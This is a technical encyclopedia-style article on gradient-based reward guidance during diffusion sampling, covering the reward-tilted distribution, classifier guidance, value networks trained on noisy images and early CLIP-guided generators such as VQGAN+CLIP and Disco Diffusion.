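# Gradient-based reward guidance during diffusion sampling

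## Diffusion sampling and the distribution that reward guidance aims for

Gradient-based reward guidance steers a diffusion model while it generates a sample. Diffusion models are neural networks that turn random noise into an image, a video or a molecule by removing the noise in many small steps. Guidance adds a reward function, which gives any finished sample a numerical score. The score might be the probability that a classifier assigns to "dog", the match between a picture and its caption, or a prediction of how people would rate the sample. At each denoising step, the sampler computes the direction in which the reward rises and moves the unfinished sample a little that way. The model's weights do not change, so one pretrained model can be used with many rewards, including ones its developers did not anticipate.

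*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) gives some typical uses of reward guidance: pictures that fit a prompt better, molecules that bind more tightly to a target protein, and proteins with improved stability. In each case the user wants a higher reward but also a sample that the model could plausibly have produced without guidance, and these goals conflict. Much of the literature balances them with the same formula, which defines the distribution that guidance should sample from. There is an exact method for sampling from this distribution, but it requires an average over images that nobody can compute for a real model. Practical methods differ mostly in what they use in place of that average.

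### Adding noise and taking it away

The standard set-up comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Write x_0 for a clean sample, say the list of an image's pixel values. Its noisy version at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + σ_t ε, with σ_t² = 1 − ᾱ_t,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, T. Ho and colleagues used T = 1000 and a schedule that leaves √ᾱ_T at about 0.006, so x_T is noise for all practical purposes. The formula jumps straight to any noise level, which makes training simple. Draw a training image, a step t and some noise ε, form x_t, and adjust the network ε_θ to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². The result is the denoiser.

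Many different clean images could lie behind the same x_t, so the denoiser cannot recover the actual ε. Squared error is smallest at the average, and a perfectly trained network therefore returns E[ε | x_t]. Solving the noising formula for x_0 turns this into the clean-image estimate, the average clean sample given the noisy state:

E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t − σ_t ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t.

Under heavy noise this average is a blur of everything that might be there, and it sharpens as the noise goes down.

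The denoiser also carries a third quantity, the score, ∇log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the density of noisy samples at level t. The score points from a noisy image toward more probable noisy images. To connect it with the clean-image estimate, note that p_t is a mixture of Gaussian bumps, one for each clean sample, centered at √ᾱ_t x_0 with variance σ_t². The gradient of one bump's logarithm is −(x_t − √ᾱ_t x_0)/σ_t². The gradient of log p_t is the average of these over the clean samples that could lie behind x_t, and since only x_0 varies in that average, rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

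E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + σ_t² ∇log p_t(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t.

Equating the two expressions for E[x_0 | x_t] gives the score as −ε_θ(x_t, t)/σ_t. The same denoiser output therefore gives both the clean-image estimate and the score.

Sampling starts from pure noise x_T and works down. With α_t = ᾱ_t/ᾱ_{t−1}, the step that Ho and colleagues use is

x_{t−1} = (x_t + (1 − α_t) ∇log p_t(x_t)) / √α_t + s_t z,

with the score computed from the denoiser, z fresh Gaussian noise and s_t its size. Each step moves uphill in log-density and then adds a little noise back. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a whole family of steps that work with the same trained network:

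x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} E[x_0 | x_t] + √(σ_{t−1}² − s_t²) ε_θ(x_t, t) + s_t z.

The sampler estimates the clean image, then adds noise back to the level of step t − 1, using partly the noise it has just predicted and partly new noise. One choice of s_t recovers the random sampler above. Setting s_t = 0 removes the new noise, so a given x_T always leads to the same image. This deterministic version, known as DDIM, also works when steps are skipped, and its inventors reported good samples 10 to 50 times faster.

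In the limit of infinitely many small steps, as Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed, random sampling follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE) that runs backward in time:

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² ∇log p_t(x)] dt + g(t) dw.

Here f and g describe the noising process and dw is the random part. An ordinary differential equation (ODE), with ½g² in place of g² and no random part, produces the same distribution at every noise level. In both equations, f and g are fixed in advance, and only the score depends on the data. Guidance relies on this, because replacing the score with that of a different distribution makes the same sampler draw from that distribution.

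Many newer image models use flow matching, which differs from diffusion more in notation than in substance. The noisy state is a straight-line blend, x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε, with t running from 0 to 1, and the network learns the average velocity v = E[ε − x_0 | x_t] along such lines. The sampler generates an image by integrating the ODE dx/dt = v from noise at t = 1 back to t = 0. The clean-image estimate is x_t − t v, and the score follows from Tweedie's formula as before. *Stochastic Sampling from Deterministic Flow Models* (2024) describes the connection starting from diffusion models, whose ODE allows the same kind of backward simulation as a flow. Dandapanthula and Boffi go the other way, from a flow to an SDE with a freely chosen amount of noise that matches the flow's distribution at every t. What follows applies to both kinds of model.

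### The reward-tilted distribution

Let p(x_0) now stand for the distribution of samples that the pretrained model produces. The target of reward guidance is

p̃(x_0) = p(x_0) exp(λ r(x_0)) / Z,

where r is the reward, λ sets the strength and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula is easiest to read as a statement about odds. Take two images whose rewards differ by 2, with λ = 1. Tilting multiplies the odds in favor of the better one by e², about 7.4. If the model makes the better image a million times rarer than the other, that factor hardly matters, and the reward gap would have to reach nearly 14 before the two became equally likely. An image that the model could never produce keeps probability zero whatever its reward.

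The exponential form is the solution of an optimization problem. Among all distributions q, the tilted one maximizes

E_q[r(x_0)] − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p: it is the average of log(q/p) under q, zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove this by maximizing over the density ratio q/p point by point. A shorter route is to write out KL(q ‖ p̃) from the definition of p̃, which gives

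E_q[r(x_0)] − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p) = (1/λ) log Z − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p̃).

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when q = p̃. So λ sets the trade-off between reward and departure from the model. *NoiseTilt* (Hwang, Min and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same objective, with β = 1/λ as the weight on the divergence. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) writes it with a cost in place of a reward. It is also a standard objective for fine-tuning.

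The penalty keeps samples close to the model's distribution, but it does not correct a faulty reward. If r overrates some odd kind of picture that the model can produce, p̃ will give that kind of picture too much probability, and even a perfect sampler would produce it too often.

### The exact guidance term

To draw from p̃ a sampler needs the score of p̃ after noising. The classifier case shows how to get it. Suppose the aim is an image of class y, and let p(y | x_t) be the probability that the clean image behind x_t belongs to that class. Bayes' rule gives p_t(x_t | y) = p_t(x_t) p(y | x_t) / p(y). Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to x_t, and p(y) drops out:

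∇log p_t(x_t | y) = ∇log p_t(x_t) + ∇log p(y | x_t).

The denoiser supplies the first term. The second is the guidance, which the sampler simply adds to the score at every step.

Classifier-free guidance, the technique behind prompt-following in text-to-image models, uses this identity in reverse. It trains one denoiser both with a condition c, such as a caption, and without it. The difference between the conditional and unconditional scores is then ∇log p(c | x_t), so no separate classifier is needed. The sampler multiplies this difference by a scale w, and values above 1 amplify the caption's effect. But this works only for conditions that were paired with examples in the training data. The network has no conditional score for a preference model released after training, or for a formula that gives the energy of a molecule. One could label the training set with the new reward and retrain,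 but reward guidance is meant to avoid changing the weights.

An arbitrary reward fits the Bayes argument after a small trick. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) introduces a yes-or-no variable O, whose probability of "yes" given a sample x_0 is proportional to exp(λ r(x_0)). If the reward has a maximum r_max, O is a biased coin that comes up heads with probability exp(λ(r(x_0) − r_max)), and the tilted distribution is the model's own distribution among the samples whose coin came up heads. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, prove the general version: a conditional distribution of this kind can match any target whose density never exceeds a fixed multiple of the model's. "Heads" now plays the part of the class y. Its probability given the noisy state is proportional to

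h_t(x_t) = E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t],

the average of the exponentiated reward over the clean samples that could lie behind x_t. The density of noisy tilted samples is p̃_t(x_t) = p_t(x_t) h_t(x_t) / Z, and its score is

∇log p̃_t(x_t) = ∇log p_t(x_t) + ∇log h_t(x_t).

The last term is the exact guidance term. With r(x_0) = log p(y | x_0) and λ = 1, it reduces to the classifier gradient ∇log p(y | x_t). For other values of λ, multiplying this gradient by λ does not give the exact term. Suppose the classifier is always certain about clean images, so that p(y | x_0) is 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to the power λ leaves it unchanged, so the exact term is the same at every strength, while the multiplied gradient grows in proportion to λ.

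Probability theorists know this construction as Doob's h-transform. It reweights the paths of a random process according to where they end, and the reweighted process turns out to be the old one with ∇log h_t added to the score. A single step shows why. Reinforcement learning has its own name for (1/λ) log h_t: the soft value function V_t, which the tutorial *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) describes as the expected future reward from an intermediate state. The best next step draws x_{t−1} with probability proportional to

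p(x_{t−1} | x_t) exp(λ V_{t−1}(x_{t−1})).

The first factor is a narrow Gaussian with variance s_t², and log h_{t−1} is nearly linear over such a small region. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts its center without changing its variance. Here the shift is s_t² ∇log h_{t−1}, which is the push.

The recipe requires the sampler's starting distribution to match the noisy tilted distribution at step T. The sampler starts from ordinary Gaussian noise, while the tilted distribution is p_T multiplied by h_T. The two agree only if h_T is constant, which requires x_T to carry no information about the final image. The random sampler of Ho and colleagues very nearly satisfies this condition. For flow models, where the user chooses the amount of noise in the SDE, Dandapanthula and Boffi use a "memoryless" schedule due to Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, with noise of size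 √(2t/(1 − t)) when t = 1 is the noisy end. That size grows without bound as t approaches 1, so practitioners use milder schedules and accept an error. For Gaussian data and a quadratic reward, this error is known to make the mean move too little and leave the variance too large.

### One case by hand

Let the data be one-dimensional with x_0 ~ N(0, 1), let the reward be r(x) = −(x − 1)², and set λ = 1. The tilted density is proportional to

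exp(−x²/2 − (x − 1)²) = exp(−(3/2)x² + 2x − 1).

Completing the square gives a constant times exp(−(3/2)(x − 2/3)²), which is a Gaussian with mean 2/3 and variance 1/3. The general formula that Dandapanthula and Boffi derive for Gaussian data gives the same mean and variance.

The reward is highest at x = 1, but at λ = 1 the tilted distribution has its mean at 2/3. Its average reward is −4/9, up from −2 for the original model, and its divergence from that model is 0.44, so the objective is −0.88. Centering a Gaussian of the same width on 1 would increase the average reward by 0.11 but the divergence by 0.28. A larger λ gives the reward more weight. The mean is 2λ/(1 + 2λ) and the variance is 1/(1 + 2λ), so at λ = 10 nearly all samples are close to 1.

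The guidance term is just as explicit. Noising leaves these data at N(0, 1) for every t, so the score is −x_t and Tweedie's formula gives E[x_0 | x_t] = √ᾱ_t x_t. The clean values behind x_t form a Gaussian around that mean with variance σ_t². Averaging exp(−(x_0 − 1)²) over it and differentiating the logarithm yields

∇log h_t(x_t) = 2√ᾱ_t (1 − √ᾱ_t x_t) / (1 + 2σ_t²).

At the noisy end, √ᾱ_t is near zero, so the guidance term is small. At the clean end, the term becomes 2(1 − x), the gradient of the reward. In between, the denominator shrinks the term because x_0 is still uncertain. Methods that evaluate the reward at a single predicted sample ignore this uncertainty and omit the denominator. At ᾱ_t = 1/2, the guidance term is 0.71 − 0.5x_t, and adding the score gives 0.71 − 1.5x_t. This is the score of a Gaussian with mean 0.47 and variance 2/3, which is the result of noising N(2/3, 1/3)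 to the same level.

### Why nobody can compute it for images

The hand calculation worked because the distribution of x_0 given x_t was a known Gaussian. For an image model, that distribution covers every image that could have produced x_t, and the denoiser gives only its mean. The mean is not enough to compute h_t, which averages a steep function of the whole image over that distribution.

h_t can instead be estimated by simulation, which means running the sampler from x_t to the end many times and averaging exp(λ r(x_0)) over the results. With a 50-step sampler and 100 completions at each step, this takes over 100,000 denoiser evaluations, compared with 50 for ordinary sampling. The estimate may still be poor, because an exponential average depends mostly on its largest terms. For example, if λ = 1 and one completion in 10,000 earns a reward 12 points above the rest, such completions make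 up about 94 percent of h_t, since e¹² is about 163,000, yet a batch of 100 will miss them 99 times in 100. Zhu and colleagues, who estimate h_t by simulation, have to set a minimum value for the estimate, because ∇log h_t is ∇h_t divided by h_t and becomes very large when the estimate of h_t is close to zero. They attribute these near-zero estimates to the pretrained model, which hardly ever produces what the user wants from such states. A better algorithm may not solve the general case either. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for certain quadratic rewards, which means that no efficient general method is known.

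Most gradient-based methods therefore apply the reward to the average clean image instead of averaging the reward over possible clean images. They compute the clean-image estimate, score it and differentiate the result. Zhu and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both describe this shortcut as common practice. The alternative is to train another network to estimate h_t, or p(y | x_t), directly from noisy images.

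## Classifiers and value models trained on noisy images

A network that takes noisy images as input can estimate p(y | x_t) or h_t in one pass, without simulating completions. An ordinary image classifier, trained only on clean images, cannot do this reliably. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, report poor results when the sampler's noisy states are fed to such a classifier. The remedy is to train the classifier on labeled images with noise added at every level the sampler will pass through.

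### Classifier guidance

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) successfully used a classifier trained on noisy images to guide sampling on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Their classifier is the first half of a denoiser-style network, with a final layer that pools its features into class probabilities. For 256×256-pixel images, it has 54 million parameters, about a tenth of the denoiser's 554 million. It takes the step t as an extra input and trains on the same noise levels as the denoiser.

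At each step the sampler computes the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for the wanted class y and shifts the mean of the next state:

x_{t−1} = μ_t + γ s_t² ∇log p(y | x_t) + s_t z.

Here μ_t is the mean without guidance, s_t² is the variance of the step, and γ is the guidance scale. With γ = 1, this is the push derived earlier for a single step.

The shift is proportional to s_t², so it disappears in DDIM, where s_t = 0. For that sampler Dhariwal and Nichol change the predicted noise instead:

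ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − γ σ_t ∇log p(y | x_t).

The score is −ε_θ/σ_t, so replacing ε_θ with ε̂ adds γ∇log p(y | x_t) to the score. The DDIM step then runs as usual, using ε̂ both to estimate the clean image and as the noise it adds back.

Three measures describe the results. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the features that a standard image classifier extracts from generated and real images, and a lower score is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region occupied by real ones. Recall is the share of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones, so it drops when samples lose variety. Dhariwal and Nichol tested an unconditional denoiser, trained without class labels, and a conditional one, which takes the label as input.

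| Denoiser (ImageNet 256×256) | Scale γ | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | no guidance | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | no guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Under Bayes' rule the guidance scale should be 1, but for the unconditional model that scale gave a worse FID than no guidance. The classifier assigned the finished samples a probability of about 50 percent for the intended class, but they did not look like that class. At scale 10 the probability rose to nearly 100 percent, and samples guided toward "Pembroke Welsh corgi" looked much more like corgis.

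The table also contains a test of the classifier's gradient. With perfect networks, the unconditional model guided at scale 1 and the conditional model without guidance would follow the same score, ∇log p_t(x_t | y), and produce the same images, but their FIDs are 33.03 and 10.94. A likely reason is that the classifier's training loss depends on its probabilities, not on their gradient with respect to the image. Small, rapid variations in the output between nearby images hardly change the probability of "corgi", but they can change the gradient's direction.

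### Why a larger scale sharpens

Multiplying the gradient by γ is the same as raising the probability to the power γ, since γ∇log p(y | x_t) = ∇log p(y | x_t)^γ. Suppose the classifier gives one noisy image a probability of 0.9 and another 0.5. With γ = 1, guidance favors the first by a factor of 1.8, and with γ = 10, by a factor of 1.8¹⁰, about 357. A larger γ therefore concentrates samples on the classifier's modes, the images it classifies most confidently, and produces fewer unusual members of the class. This raises precision but lowers recall. FID is worse when either fidelity or variety is poor, so it is best at an intermediate γ.

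A small guidance scale suffices for the conditional denoiser because it is already conditioned on the label. In theory, guiding it at scale γ corresponds to an exponent of 1 + γ on the label likelihood.

Dhariwal and Nichol justify large guidance scales γ as sampling with a sharpened classifier. This is correct at each noise level separately, but the sharpened distributions at different levels are not noised versions of a single distribution, because multiplying the gradient does not give the exact guidance term for a stronger tilt. In practice, γ has to be tuned. With 250 steps, the best values were 0.5, 1 and 4 for images 128, 256 and 512 pixels wide. With 25 DDIM steps, they were 1.25, 2.5 and 9.

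Sharpening the denoiser's own distribution does not give the same benefit. Dhariwal and Nichol tried shrinking the noise in each step and, separately, scaling up the score. Both produced smooth, blurry pictures with low precision and low recall. The improvement thus depends on the class information the classifier adds.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) questions the improvement by comparing classifier guidance to an adversarial attack, which follows a classifier's gradient to change its prediction without visibly changing the image. It also suggests that guided samples may do well on classifier-based metrics such as FID partly because guidance resembles the training of GANs (generative adversarial networks), which are known to do well on those metrics. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples, and their corgi images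 at scale 10 support this. Their unconvincing samples at scale 1 better fit the comparison to an adversarial attack.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) adds adversarial attacks to the training of a classifier for noisy images, which tends to make the classifier's gradients match visible features. Human raters compared pairs of images made from the same class and random seed, one guided by the standard classifier and one by the adversarially trained classifier, and clearly preferred the latter. FID also improved. Both results suggest that the gradients of a classifier trained on noise alone can be improved.

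### What the network must learn

A classifier trained on noisy images has the correct training target, although its learned gradient may be inaccurate. The usual classification loss is lowest when the network outputs the true p(y | x_t), and the gradient of log p(y | x_t) is the exact guidance term at λ = 1. For a general reward, the obvious approach is to train a network with squared error to predict r(x_0) from x_t. The conditional mean minimizes squared error, so the network learns E[r(x_0) | x_t]. The exact guidance term is instead the gradient of log E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t].

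An example with two outcomes shows how far apart these can be. Let λ = 1, and let the clean image behind x_t have reward 10 with probability q and reward 0 otherwise. Regression learns 10q, while the exact quantity is log(1 − q + q e¹⁰). At q = 0.01 the values are 0.1 and 5.4. Guidance uses only their slopes, and those disagree in a more awkward way:

| Probability q of the good outcome | Slope of 10q | Slope of log(1 − q + q e¹⁰) |
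|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.0 |

Guidance from a regression model is ten times too weak when a good outcome is unlikely and five times too strong when its probability is one half, so no single guidance scale can correct both errors. Regression gives nearly the right guidance only when λ times the spread of possible rewards is small, because log E[exp(λr) | x_t] is then close to λE[r | x_t].

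Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed a loss that has the right minimum. Draw K clean samples, add noise to all of them at the same level t, and let a network f give each noisy sample a number. Then minimize

−Σ_i exp(λ r(x_0^i)) log [ exp f(x_t^i, t) / Σ_j exp f(x_t^j, t) ].

The bracket turns the network's K numbers into shares that sum to one, and the loss is lower when samples whose clean versions score well get larger shares. For a given noisy sample, the weight exp(λ r(x_0)) averages to h_t(x_t) over the clean images that could have produced it. The loss is therefore lowest when the shares are proportional to h_t, which makes f equal to log h_t plus a constant that drops out of the gradient. Lu and colleagues prove that the gradient is exact for any K above 1, given unlimited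 data and network capacity.

A single very high reward can dominate this loss because its weight is an exponential. Lu and colleagues divide the weights by their sum over the K samples, which makes training much more stable but introduces a bias that shrinks as K grows. The rare-reward problem from the simulation of h_t remains. If almost no training image scores well, most batches contain nothing for the network to learn from.

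On two-dimensional toy problems, the contrastive loss beat both regression and the shortcut of scoring the clean-image estimate, most clearly at large λ. Lu and colleagues also tested their method in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from recorded actions without trying new ones. It averaged 86.6 on simulated robot locomotion, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser, an earlier system that guides with a regression network. The two systems also differ in other ways, including the number of diffusion steps, so the toy problems are clearer evidence about the loss.

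For ImageNet classes, where the ordinary classifier loss already has the right minimum, the contrastive loss made almost no difference. At 256×256, its FID was 4.74 with the conditional denoiser, against 4.59 for classifier guidance, and 32.53 against 33.03 with the unconditional denoiser. Both losses are exact in theory but gave the same poor result at scale 1, which suggests that the problem there is what a finite network learns, not the choice of loss. The contrastive loss has the advantage of comparing images with one another and needing no list of classes. A closely related loss was used to train the noise-aware version of CLIP, an image–caption matching network, that guided the text-to-image system GLIDE.

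### Classifiers from a few minutes of labels

Guidance with a yes-or-no judgment is as simple as in the classifier case. Yoon and colleagues use such judgments to stop a model from producing a particular kind of unwanted image. A person marks samples as acceptable or not, and a small network learns the probability that an image is acceptable. The target is the model's distribution multiplied by that probability, which is the reward-tilted distribution with the log-probability as reward and λ = 1.

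| Unwanted feature | Unwanted examples used | Labeling time | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed 7s among handwritten digits | 10 | under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Watermarks on churches | 30 | about 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Human faces in pictures of tench, a fish | 30 | up to 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Visibly broken bedrooms | 100 | about 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
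| Stray text in photos of a human | 100 | up to 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

The digit experiment uses the basic method, with a classifier trained on noisy images. A person labeled about 100 images to find ten crossed 7s. Yoon and colleagues then trained five classifiers, each on those ten and a different random draw of ten acceptable digits, and multiplied their outputs so that one low score is enough to count against an image. This ensemble cut crossed 7s to 0.60 percent of generated images, compared with 1.30 percent for a single classifier. Adding correction steps from training-free guidance reduced this to 0.42 percent. Some of the ensemble's benefit may come from stronger guidance, because where the five classifiers agree, their product is the fifth power of one classifier's output, which is equivalent to setting γ to 5.

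For the harder cases (the watermarks, the bedrooms and the stray text from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion), Yoon and colleagues gave up noise training and went back to applying classifiers of clean images to the clean-image estimate. They had so few labels that they needed a network already pretrained on images, and such networks are rarely available for noisy inputs.

The tench model produced mostly unwanted images, so labels were collected in three rounds, each time from samples guided by the latest classifier. After the first round, 17.8 percent of guided samples still contained faces. Using the same classifier as a filter worked less well. Discarding every image that scored below 0.8 removed about three quarters of the output, and 29.8 percent of the remaining images still contained faces.

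These effects are large for so little labeling, but the tasks are narrow and Yoon and colleagues did the labeling themselves. They measured how many unwanted images remained but judged variety only by looking at the samples.

### Value networks for large reward models

Models of human preference need very large collections of images and judgments to train on, and repeating that training on noisy images for every new reward would take a lot of compute. Reward models also take pixels as input, whereas many current generators remove noise from a compressed code, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels only at the end.

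*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gets around this by joining parts of two existing networks. The noisy latent enters the first layers of the diffusion model, which can already process noisy inputs. A small connecting layer passes the resulting features to the later layers of the reward model, which produce the score. To choose where to join the networks, the method tries many pairs of layers. For each pair, it fits a linear map from the diffusion model's features of a noisy latent to the reward model's features of the clean image, then keeps the pair with the smallest error. It then briefly trains the connecting layer and the reward layers to reproduce the original reward model's score for the clean image. The diffusion layers stay fixed, and the training images need no human labels.

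The whole procedure takes 7 to 10 GPU-hours for 512×512 images and 24 to 32 for 1024×1024. The reward model keeps much of its accuracy on noisy images. HPSv3, a preference model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, matches human preferences 85.5 percent of the time on one benchmark of clean images. Its stitched version matches them 84.5 percent of the time when the input is half noise (t = 0.5 in flow matching) and 75.7 percent at t = 0.9.

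Training minimizes squared error on the reward, so the network learns E[r | x_t], which has the same error as in the two-outcome example. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* acknowledges this but uses the simpler target because training was more stable.

As a guide, the stitched network competes with diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which scores the clean-image estimate and carries the gradient back through the reward model, the decoder and the denoiser. With the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the preference model HPSv2 as reward, the stitched network cut the time per image from 52.8 to 16.5 seconds and peak memory from 56 to 26 GB. The HPSv2 score rose slightly, from 0.335 to 0.348. A held-out reward is more informative, and here it is ImageReward, another model of human preference:

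| Reward used for guidance | ImageReward, no guidance | ImageReward, DPS | ImageReward, stitched network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.22 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The stitched network beats DPS in every row of the table. With CLIP as the reward, though, both methods produce much worse images than the model does without guidance. A better gradient doesn't fix this, because the CLIP reward omits much of what people care about.

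Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, train a small network from scratch to predict exp(λ r(x_0)) from the noisy latent and the prompt. They use squared error, so the network's ideal output is exactly h_t, and the gradient of its logarithm is the guidance. The network adds two convolutional layers and a five-layer perceptron, 72 MB in total, on top of the generator's own image and text encoders. To keep the gradient well behaved, they also add a penalty that pushes the guided score toward the score of images that people preferred.

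Ouyang and colleagues trained the network for 92 GPU-hours on 583,000 pairs of images with human preferences and tested it on SDXL-Turbo, a model that can generate an image in a single step. Its guidance raised the images' scores on PickScore, a preference model, from 22.14 to 23.08. Guidance that scored the clean-image estimate instead raised them only to 22.34. Of two fine-tuned versions of the related model SDXL, one scored 22.64 after 4,800 GPU-hours of training and the other scored 23.06 after 234.

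Ouyang and colleagues train the guidance network only at t = T, which is an unusual test because the true h_T is nearly constant there and its gradient is close to zero. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the penalty rather than from an accurate estimate of h_T. It is still unknown whether the network would work as well along a full sampling path.

### The price of a network for each reward

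These networks take much less compute to train than a generator. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier took 46 GPU-days and the denoiser 916. In a comparison with a less thoroughly trained denoiser, they cut the classifier's training to 14 GPU-days, and FID rose only from 6.49 to 6.68. However, each network has a narrow use. Lu and colleagues trained three networks to tint images red, green or blue. A network also depends on the generator's noise levels and, for latent models, on its latent space. Where the loss contains exp(λr), as in the contrastive method and that of Ouyang and colleagues, the strength λ is fixed during training. Multiplying the gradient afterwards gives a different distribution from the one a new λ would define.

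Training on noisy images gives the sampler a gradient defined on the noisy states it visits, without differentiating through the denoiser. It also provably smooths that gradient, though the robust-classifier experiment indicates that smoothing by noise is not enough by itself. The comparison with DPS cannot show how much smoothness contributes, because the stitched network differs from DPS in both the quantity it estimates and the path the gradient takes.

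Training is worthwhile for repeated use. The stitched HPSv2 network saves about 36 seconds per image over DPS, so it makes up for 10 GPU-hours of training after roughly 1,000 images on the same hardware, and 32 GPU-hours after about 3,200. Someone who wants a dozen images, or who is still changing the reward every day, will do better with a reward model that needs no further training.

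## CLIP-guided image generation, 2021–2022

Reward guidance without retraining became popular through CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in early 2021 to measure how well a caption fits an image. Within months, programmers and artists were using CLIP's gradient to make pictures from text with image generators that took no text input. They shared much of this work in free notebooks (web pages with code that anyone could run) before papers on it appeared.

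### CLIP's score as a reward

CLIP has two networks. One maps an image x to an embedding vector e_img(x), and the other maps a caption c to an embedding vector e_txt(c). Training on batches of image-caption pairs raises the dot product e_img(x) · e_txt(c) when the caption belongs to the image and lowers it when the caption comes from another pair in the batch.

With unlimited data and capacity, CLIP's contrastive loss is lowest when the dot product of the image and text embeddings, times a learned scale, equals log [p(c | x) / p(c)] plus a constant, where x is the image and c is the caption. Since p(c) does not depend on the image, the gradient of the scaled dot product with respect to x would then be ∇log p(c | x), the same gradient a classifier supplies in classifier guidance. With CLIP, however, the "class" can be any sentence the user types, and there are no class labels to collect.

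This gradient can guide any differentiable generator, because backpropagation carries it from CLIP's output through the pixels to the generator's input. The alternative at the time was to train a large text-to-image model on captioned images, as OpenAI had done with DALL-E, a 12-billion-parameter model that outsiders could not download. Ryan Murdock's *The Big Sleep* (2021) was among the first programs to steer a GAN with CLIP instead.

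### VQGAN+CLIP

The best-known of the early systems became public in April 2021, and Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, described it a year later. Murdock had developed a very similar technique at the same time but did not release it. The generator, VQGAN, is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a grid of vectors, z, and its decoder turns the grid back into an image after replacing each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. VQGAN+CLIP leaves both networks alone and optimizes z for one picture at a time:

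1. Start from an image of random pixels, or from an existing picture to be edited, and encode it as z.
2. Round z to the codebook and decode it into an image.
3. Take many random crops of the image. Flip, tilt and distort them at random, shift their colors and add a little noise.
4. Embed every crop with CLIP, measure the squared angle between its embedding and the caption's, and average over the crops.
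5. Add a penalty α · mean(z²), pass the gradient of the total back to z, and update z with Adam, a standard optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.15.

Crowson and colleagues repeat steps 2 to 5 for 400 iterations. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the method passes the gradient through it unchanged.

The crops matter a great deal because a gradient from a single view of the image is noisy and can raise the score through details that work only at one exact position and scale. Averaging over many views favors changes that raise the score in most of them. Without augmentation, the pictures were unstructured. Crowson and colleagues also tested the distortions separately. Tilting and shifting reduced clutter and unwanted copies of the subject, perspective changes made the 3D geometry more consistent, and added noise separated the foreground from the background. Their evidence is a set of example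 pictures, without scores. They also found that crops that cut out the object named in the caption caused no trouble in practice.

Patches of stray texture remained even with crops, so the penalty on z was added to suppress them. It serves roughly the same purpose as the KL divergence in the reward-tilted objective, but it is a crude substitute because it measures only how far z is from zero, and a small z can still decode into an image that no photographer or painter would produce. No other term in the loss accounts for how probable the image is.

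People rated how well the results matched 12 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN+CLIP averaged 4.6, against 2.7 for minDALL-E, a small public imitation of DALL-E, even though each minDALL-E image was the best of five tries and VQGAN+CLIP got only one. However, Crowson and colleagues chose the prompts and told raters to prioritize matching the text over image quality, so the scores are weak evidence of realism. The system was slow, taking about three minutes per picture on a V100, a data-center GPU, but it could run on the free GPUs of Google's Colab service. Websites built on it had generated more than 10 million pictures by the time the paper appeared.

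### From notebooks to Disco Diffusion

Later in 2021 Katherine Crowson, who originated VQGAN+CLIP, published notebooks that replaced VQGAN with a diffusion model. One used OpenAI's unconditional ImageNet model at 256×256 pixels, and another used a 512×512 model she had fine-tuned. Neither model took text as input, so only CLIP's gradient guided the image toward the prompt. The denoiser moved the image toward more probable images at every step, which nothing in VQGAN+CLIP did.

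An artist known as Somnai turned the notebook into Disco Diffusion, whose first version dates from October 29, 2021. Other contributors cut the number of steps from 1,000 to between 15 and 100, let several CLIP models score the same picture, and added animation.

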